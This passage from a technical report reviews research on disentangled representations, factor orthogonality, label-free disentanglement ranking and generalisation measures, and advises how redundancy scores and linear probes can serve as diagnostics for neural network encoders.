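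The experiments used dSprites and a set of photographs of objects held by a robot arm. Disentanglement scores did not predict accuracy on the new combinations, and strengthening the disentanglement penalty lowered accuracy. A likely reason, at least for β-VAE, is that its penalty also removes information about the input, as the section on reconstruction showed.

Xu and colleagues also found that reading the factors from layers just before or after the ten latent channels often generalised better than reading them from the channels themselves. Autoencoders that describe each image with a sequence of up to ten discrete symbols, instead of ten continuous numbers, often generalised better too. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that both Xu and colleagues and Montero and colleagues used VAEs that give each factor a single number. The two groups' negative results may therefore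 not apply to encoders that use several channels per factor.

Mahon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. They chose a shape and a size, removed every image with that combination, and trained an encoder on the rest. They trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the channels, and tested it on the missing combination. Nearly all the methods failed. After correcting for chance, the accuracy for shape and size together was at most 30% on 3dshapes and close to zero on dSprites and the robot-arm images. Even a fully supervised method scored zero, although it classified randomly chosen test images almost perfectly.

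The differences between methods on 3dshapes nevertheless tracked the disentanglement scores:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 |
| DCI completeness | 0.82 |
| MIG | 0.80 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.74 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.71 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.47 |

Mahon and colleagues proposed single-neuron classification alongside neuron knockout. It measures how accurately a factor's paired channel predicts it without help from the others.

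These correlations are evidence of a relationship on only one dataset, because accuracy on the other two was too low to vary much. They also depend partly on one method. Across the average results for the six methods that the paper scored with the new metrics, the correlation for single-neuron classification is 0.90, but it falls to 0.67 without the most accurate method. That method used some labels in training, which could have improved both its score and its accuracy.

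Single-neuron classification also partly measures informativeness, because a channel can't predict a factor that the encoder has lost. Mahon and colleagues attribute its advantage over neuron knockout to redundancy. If other channels also encode the factor, neuron knockout gives a lower score, but a classifier can still use the paired channel. However, MIG and DCI completeness also penalise duplicate channels, and they predicted accuracy nearly as well as single-neuron classification. The results therefore don't establish whether redundancy helps or harms.

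Changes in the images can cause problems similar to those caused by new combinations. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that encoders were typically unreliable on images unlike their training data, regardless of how disentangled they were, and sometimes misjudged even factors whose values were familiar. Nai and colleagues cite Dittadi and colleagues (2020) as evidence that disentanglement helps when data shift. They say their own results closely align with those of Träuble and colleagues (2021), who studied the transfer of robot control from simulation to real robots.

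Giving a network the true factors doesn't guarantee that it will handle new combinations of them. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* supplied the true factors directly instead of using an encoder. The task was to copy one property of an object onto another object, for example to make a circle red, after training without any red squares. The experiment tested only single layers, and one designed to bind each value to its property had a lower error on the missing combinations than a standard attention layer or a ResNet layer. All three received the true factors, so differences in disentanglement can't explain the gap.

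### Orthogonal factor directions

In February 2026, Uselis and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They assumed that linear probes handle every new combination and asked what this implies about the representation. Their theorem covers k factors with two values each and makes three demands:

- Every combination of values has a region of the representation space where the probes would predict it.
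- Probes trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- The predicted probabilities are the same whichever permitted subset the probes were trained on.

A permitted subset contains either just over half of all combinations or only k + 1 of them. The smaller subset consists of one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one factor. With ten factors, the two sizes are 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

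If the probes meet these demands when trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the representation must be a sum with one vector per factor:

representation of a red square = vector for red + vector for square

Changing red to blue must therefore shift the representation by the same amount for every shape. This shift is the factor direction for colour. The theorem also requires the directions of different factors to be orthogonal. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

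Suppose a red square is at (0, 0), and changing its colour to blue moves it to (1, 0). Changing its shape to a circle also moves it one unit, but in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. The red circle is then at (0.6, 0.8) and the blue circle at (1.6, 0.8).

If we train a colour probe on everything except red circles, the widest-margin boundary is halfway between the red square and the blue square, where the first channel equals 0.5. The red circle has a first-channel value of 0.6, so the probe classifies it as blue. If the directions were orthogonal, the red circle would be at (0, 1) and the probe would classify it correctly.

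Perfect accuracy alone doesn't require orthogonality, however. With a cosine of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the probes classify all four combinations correctly whichever one is missing from training. But the colour probe would be less confident about the red circle, because the red circle lies closer to the boundary. Only the third demand rules out this drop in confidence. Uselis and colleagues call that demand an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

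### Orthogonal directions are not uncorrelated channels

Whether factor directions are orthogonal depends on how the representation moves when one factor changes, not on how often different combinations of factor values occur in the data. Correlation between channels depends on how often those combinations occur and on which axes we use to describe the space. The following examples have two factors, a and b, each with variance 1.

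| Factors | Channels | Correlation between channels | Cosine between factor directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.6 | a and b | 0.6 | 0 |
| Independent | 2a − b and 2a + b | 0.6 | 0 |
| Independent | 2a − 2b and a + b | 0 | −0.6 |

In the first row, the channels are correlated only because the factors are. In the second, raising a by 1 moves the representation by (2, 2), and raising b by 1 moves it by (−1, 1). These directions are orthogonal, but the channels are correlated because a has a larger effect than b. In the third row, the directions are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which are far from orthogonal, but the channels are uncorrelated.

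Orthogonal directions also don't have to line up with the channels. Rotating the whole representation preserves every angle, so the 45-degree example from the previous section meets Uselis and colleagues' conditions even though its MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement scores are all zero.

The conditions are also compatible with extreme redundancy. The copied channels a, a, b and b have factor directions of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are orthogonal. If 512 channels encoded only ten two-valued factors as a sum of vectors, their values would vary along only ten directions, and in most such encoders every channel would be an exact linear combination of the others. Uselis and colleagues prove that k factors need at least k dimensions, but they set no upper limit on the number of channels.

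### Tests on large pretrained models

Most of the older experiments used small VAEs. Uselis and colleagues tested their predictions on much larger public encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each of three datasets and tested them on unseen combinations.

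To measure how closely each encoder followed the sum formula, they estimated a vector for each factor value by averaging the representations of all inputs with that value. After restricting the representations to the directions the probes used and whitening them, they calculated the share of variance that the sums of these vectors explained. This share was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher share also classified new combinations more accurately.

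The directions for different factors were close to orthogonal, with an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Changes within the same factor had a similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55, so changing a factor moved the representation in a fairly consistent direction.

The theorem doesn't show that increasing this share would cause better generalisation in a real encoder. Informativeness could again explain part of the correlation, because if an encoder represents the factors noisily, the sums explain less of its variance and the probes make more mistakes. The combinations were also new only to the probes. If the encoder was trained on a large collection of web images, its training data may have included similar ones.

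Abbasi and colleagues (2024) applied conventional disentanglement scores, such as DCI, to CLIP models. According to Uselis and colleagues, models with higher scores were more accurate on images of unusual object-attribute pairings. To apply the scores, Abbasi and colleagues had to work out which parts of the representation belonged to objects and which to attributes, which they did by encoding single words or generated images of isolated objects and attributes. Uselis and colleagues object that this assumes a phrase's representation is the sum of its words' representations.

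### Ranking models without factor labels

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a label-free disentanglement score called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It assumes that disentangled models trained on the same data resemble each other, while entangled models are each entangled in their own way. A simple version works as follows:

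1. Train many models with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. For two of the models, calculate the absolute correlation between each channel of one and each channel of the other.
3. For each channel that carries information, square its strongest correlation and divide by the sum of its correlations with all the other model's channels. Average the results over both models.
4. Repeat for other pairs. A model's score is the median over its comparisons.

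Two models with the same channels score 1, even if the order or signs of the channels differ. If each model has two independent Gaussian channels, and one model's channels are a 45-degree rotation of the other's, the two models score only 0.35.

This is consistent with the theorem that an encoder's channels can't reveal a rotation, because UDR also uses whether separate training runs arrive at the same axes. Duan and colleagues rely on work by Rolínek and colleagues (2019), which showed that standard VAE designs push different channels to have locally orthogonal effects on the decoder's output. Training therefore favours some axes over others. UDR may not work for training methods that don't do this.

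Duan and colleagues tested their Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) on 5,400 models, covering six VAE methods, six settings per method, 50 seeds per setting and three datasets. On the two datasets with fully known factors, UDR's average Spearman correlation with four supervised disentanglement scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The supervised scores' average correlation with each other was 0.67.

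The UDR paper compared UDR with later performance on only two tasks. The first was fairness, which measures how little a classifier's predictions change when a factor that should be irrelevant changes. UDR had a correlation of 0.80 with fairness, compared with an average of 0.72 for the supervised scores. The second was how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned to sort objects into groups, which had a correlation of 0.56 with UDR. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the model UDR ranked best than with the one it ranked worst.

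Neither result shows that UDR predicts accuracy in general. UDR doesn't penalise a model for leaving out factors, and Duan and colleagues note that such models often score higher than complete ones. In one example, a model with three informative channels scored 0.90, while one with ten scored 0.21. Leaving out factors could improve fairness, because a classifier's predictions can't depend on a property that the encoder has discarded, but the same encoder would be useless for a task that needed that property.

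*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also compares runs with different seeds, but by how the decoder's internal activity develops during training. If the runs develop similarly, the method treats their shared settings as good for disentanglement. It scores the group as a whole, so it can help choose settings but can't identify the best run. In tests on dSprites, the ranking agreed with supervised scores and with performance on the same two kinds of task, fairness and learning to group objects.

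Both methods need several training runs with the same settings, which makes them impractical for someone choosing among finished public encoders.

### Why the results differ

Whether separate channels help depends on the model that uses them. Suppose the task is to predict whether factor a is positive, and a and b are independent Gaussian factors. If a has its own channel, a single threshold on that channel always gives the right answer. If the channels are rotated by 45 degrees, the best single threshold on one channel is right only 75% of the time. A linear probe can be right every time in both cases. On the rotated channels, a deep enough decision tree can come close by combining many thresholds, but it will usually need more examples to learn them.

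The choice of probe also changes how informative an encoder appears. When Mahon and colleagues predicted the factors of dSprites from the channels of a β-VAE, a linear classifier averaged 46% accuracy and a small neural network averaged 89%. Nai and colleagues' finding that informativeness predicts accuracy therefore concerns information that a linear classifier can extract. An encoder could encode every factor and still score badly on their measure of informativeness.

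Most of this evidence comes from artificial datasets with five to seven factors, where researchers can produce every combination and label every factor. In natural photographs, many factors are correlated and most have no labels. A channel that mixes colour with texture would look perfectly modular if the dataset had labels only for colour and shape.

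## How should a redundancy measure be used as a diagnostic?

A redundancy measure is safest as an alarm for training runs that have gone wrong. Ranking networks or explaining what their channels represent takes much stronger evidence, so the first step is to decide what the score is for. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

Detecting collapse is the easiest use to test, because the score only has to separate runs known to have collapsed from healthy ones. Correlation is undefined for a channel that never changes, so researchers should also track each channel's variance.

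Choosing among runs of one recipe is harder, since the score must rank healthy runs by accuracy. To compare architectures, that ranking must also hold across changes in width, depth and training objective. Interpretability claims, such as that channel 7 represents colour, concern what a channel represents rather than how accurate the model is, so testing them requires known factors or experiments that change one factor at a time.

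### A correlation created by the learning rate

Suppose a researcher trains eight networks, four at each of two learning rates. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Network | Redundancy at rate 0.1 | Accuracy at rate 0.1 | Redundancy at rate 0.001 | Accuracy at rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 89% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 91% | 0.62 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 88% | 0.64 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 90% | 0.66 | 79% |

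Across all eight networks, the correlation between redundancy and accuracy is −0.97, but among networks trained at the same learning rate it is exactly zero. The lower learning rate raises redundancy and separately lowers accuracy, so the redundancy score doesn't help predict accuracy once the learning rate is known. Penalising redundancy wouldn't improve these networks' accuracy either.

Establishing this on real data would take more than eight networks. The overall trend is about 25 points of accuracy per unit of redundancy, and redundancy varies by only 0.06 among networks with the same learning rate, so the expected difference in accuracy is only 1.5 points. Accuracy varies by 3 points among those networks, which could easily hide an effect of that size.

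Pooling can also hide a relationship, as it did for RankMe in the comparison of 260 vision models.

### Varying one setting at a time

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a general method in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including learning rate, depth, width and dropout. They tested how well about 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap (test error minus training error).

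They stopped training each network when it reached roughly the same training loss. Otherwise, the loss could predict the generalisation gap, and so could anything else that changes during training. The small differences in loss that remained still had some predictive value. Yavuz and Yanikoglu's searches would have benefited from this control.

The method uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of networks that the redundancy measure and the generalisation gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

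1. Take a group of networks that differ in only one setting, such as depth, and calculate τ within the group.
2. Average over all the groups for that setting.
3. Average the results over the seven settings. Jiang and colleagues call this final number Ψ.

Ordinary τ can look respectable even when Ψ is low. A measure that captures depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

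To show what a good score looks like, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This gave a τ of 0.71 and a Ψ of 0.49. Even a nearly perfect measure of the gap can therefore have a Ψ well below 1, because many networks that differ in one setting generalise almost equally well.

Their second test uses conditional mutual information. It groups the networks by up to two settings, such as learning rate and depth, and measures how much knowing which network in a pair has the higher score reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. Both networks in a pair come from the same group. The result is the lowest value across all choices of settings. In the invented example, which uses accuracy instead of the gap, knowing which network has higher redundancy removes 25% of the uncertainty across all pairs, but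 none once the networks are grouped by learning rate.

This test ignores the direction of the correlation. A measure based on the largest singular value of each layer had a τ of −0.54, so it usually ranked networks in the wrong order. It was still more informative than the other norm-based measures, because a reliably reversed ranking is informative. Researchers disagree about whether less redundancy is better, so a study of redundancy should also report the sign of the correlation. Neither test can rule out a common cause that the researchers didn't record.

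### Looking for the worst case

A measure's average accuracy can hide cases where it always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They changed one setting at a time, for example from two layers to three, and trained ten networks with different random seeds for each value. Across the 100 resulting pairs, they counted how often each measure wrongly predicted which network would generalise better. Each of the 24 measures was wrong on all 100 pairs for at least one change.

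They also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was within the noise. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained, because width had so little effect on generalisation in these networks. A redundancy study needs the same filter, since many redundancy scores change with width even when accuracy doesn't.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, add that a measure should stay stable when the network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and tracked the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. It was one of the better measures in the 2019 study. With the Adam optimiser, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000 but barely affected test error. With noisy labels, the path norm rose with the amount of noise at one of these learning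 rates and fell at the other.

They suggest continuing to record a measure after training accuracy reaches 100%, to see whether it drifts while the network's performance stays the same. The coupling index would do badly on this check, since it kept rising in the wide CIFAR-100 networks after validation accuracy had levelled off. They also check whether a measure responds to the difficulty of the data. One popular measure gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

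*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition that shows how hard it is to pass such tests. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. The organisers ranked the entries by conditional mutual information on networks that the entrants hadn't seen.

The winning measure came from Natekar and Sharma (2020), *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. It multiplied the spread of representations within each class, relative to the distance between classes, by the error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. It scored between 9 and 44 out of 100 on the four final tasks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 26 with one type of architecture and 0 with another. This measure uses class labels, so a score computed from the channels alone is based on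 less information.

### Checks on the score itself

Some checks require no new training. The first is to score every network on the same inputs. If the networks have different widths, researchers can draw several random sets of, say, 512 channels from each and average the scores. This removes the direct effect of width on measures such as RankMe, though it compares samples of channels instead of whole representations.

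The next check is to shuffle each channel's values across inputs, as described earlier, to get a null value for the score. Each channel must be shuffled separately, because using the same order for every channel leaves the correlations unchanged. With 1,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation after shuffling should be about 0.001.

With 512 channels, the null value varies by only about 0.000004 between shuffles. A score of 0.0011 would be far above chance, but the excess corresponds to a typical true correlation of just 0.01. Shuffling can therefore detect dependence between channels that may be too weak to matter.

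Shuffling can also show whether a spectral measure is picking up correlation or unequal variance. It raises the effective rank of the pair with correlation 0.6 from 1.65 to 2, but leaves the independent pair with unequal variances at 1.65.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the data, but the comparison is unfair if the measure's settings put the untrained network at a disadvantage. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested an untrained image encoder with linear probes. The probes explained 33% of the variance in object positions with a fixed ridge penalty and 66% with a tuned one. The fixed penalty lowered the score because the untrained encoder's channels varied less.

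Recomputing the redundancy score after rotating or whitening the channels shows what the score responds to. For example, a rotation can remove the correlation between two channels without changing the predictions of an unpenalised linear probe, which are the same under any invertible linear remixing. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a similar case for linear classifiers, where doubling the weights doubles a well-known error bound but leaves every prediction unchanged.

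The redundancy score of the original channels can be compared with the scores of many random rotations. If the original score is no lower than most of the others, training has not found unusually independent axes. Whitening can help show whether a probe is limited by an uneven spectrum or by missing information, the question raised earlier about Bi and colleagues' encoders. If accuracy stays low after whitening, even with a more flexible probe, the encoder has probably lost the information.

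### Does the score add anything?

Someone with labels can often measure accuracy directly. For example, 1,000 held-out images give an 80% accuracy estimate a standard error of about 1.3 points. A redundancy score should therefore improve on validation loss or a probe that takes little compute, or be usable when neither is available.

To test whether a redundancy score adds information beyond validation loss, researchers can predict the final accuracy of past runs from validation loss alone, then add the score and check whether predictions improve on runs left out of the fit. For Whetten and colleagues' speech models, the final error rate had a correlation of −0.90 with early rank and about 0.95 with a brief labelled test. If the two early scores had a correlation of about −0.95 with each other, adding the rank to a linear prediction that already used the brief test would not improve it, despite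 the rank's strong correlation with the error rate.

Testing many scores on many datasets also produces some strong correlations by chance. Arputharaj and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, which is a sensible minimum precaution.

### What a linear probe shows about a representation

Researchers often argue that a network represents a quantity by showing that a linear probe can predict that quantity. In October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues argued that this is weak evidence. A wide enough network with random weights computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation with two factors, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 channels.

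They propose three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, fits a linear regression from the factors to the channels and calculates the share of the channels' total variance that it explains. A regression on r factors can't explain more variance than lies along the channels' first r principal axes, so the explained variance should be read as a fraction of that maximum.

They applied this to DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder, using drawings of four people and two animals whose positions gave 12 factors. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions. In the other direction, the positions explained 21% of the variance in the channels in one of two drawing styles, against a ceiling of 61%. This is 35% of the explainable variance, compared with 5% for the untrained encoder. The positions are a substantial part of what DINOv3 represents, but most of the variance in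 its channels reflects something else.

The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the largest principal axes are linear functions of the factors. The third trains a probe on drawings in one style and tests it on drawings in the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained encoder. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, though. Even after Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions to suit the new style, the DINOv3 probes explained only 16% and 31% of the variance in the two directions of transfer.

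None of these tests measures redundancy. If the channels are a, a, b and b, the factors a and b explain all of their variance, even though every channel has an exact copy. Two channels made by rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees are also fully explained by those factors, even though neither channel matches a single factor.

A very even spectrum forces reverse predictivity down. If 512 channels were perfectly isotropic, 12 factors could explain at most 2.3% of their variance. An encoder trained towards isotropy, as in LeJEPA, would therefore get a low raw score, however well it represented the factors.

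A low score isn't necessarily a fault in other encoders either. Probes predicted the positions best from the largest of three DINOv3 models, even though it devoted the smallest share of its variance to them. A general-purpose encoder should represent much more than 12 positions. The test also assumes that factors are represented along straight lines. If two channels store only the sine and cosine of an angle, a linear fit on the angle explains just 30% of their variance.

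The comparison with an untrained encoder can also mislead. On two standard sets of artificial images, the pretrained encoder allowed better predictions of the factors than its untrained version but had lower reverse predictivity. Most of the untrained encoders' variance lay in very few directions (participation ratios of at most 3.8, compared with 8.7 to 16.6 after training), which makes it easier for a few factors to explain a large share of that variance.

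### Matching the measure to the use

The table pairs each use with measures that suit it and the conclusion that a good result still wouldn't justify.

| Use | Suitable measures and evidence | Conclusion it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting collapse | Each channel's variance, plus effective rank, compared with healthy runs of the same recipe | A run that hasn't collapsed will be accurate |
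| Choosing among training runs | RankMe or another spectral score, if it ranked earlier runs correctly within each learning rate and improved on validation loss | Lowering redundancy would raise accuracy, or the score will work for another recipe |
| Comparing architectures | A small labelled probe on the intended task, with label-free scores at equal width as a supplement | The less redundant architecture is better |
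| Supporting a claim about interpretability | Several disentanglement scores with a random-encoder baseline, reverse predictivity with its ceiling, transfer to new conditions, and edits to single channels | Uncorrelated channels represent separate factors, or a factor that a probe can predict has its own channel |
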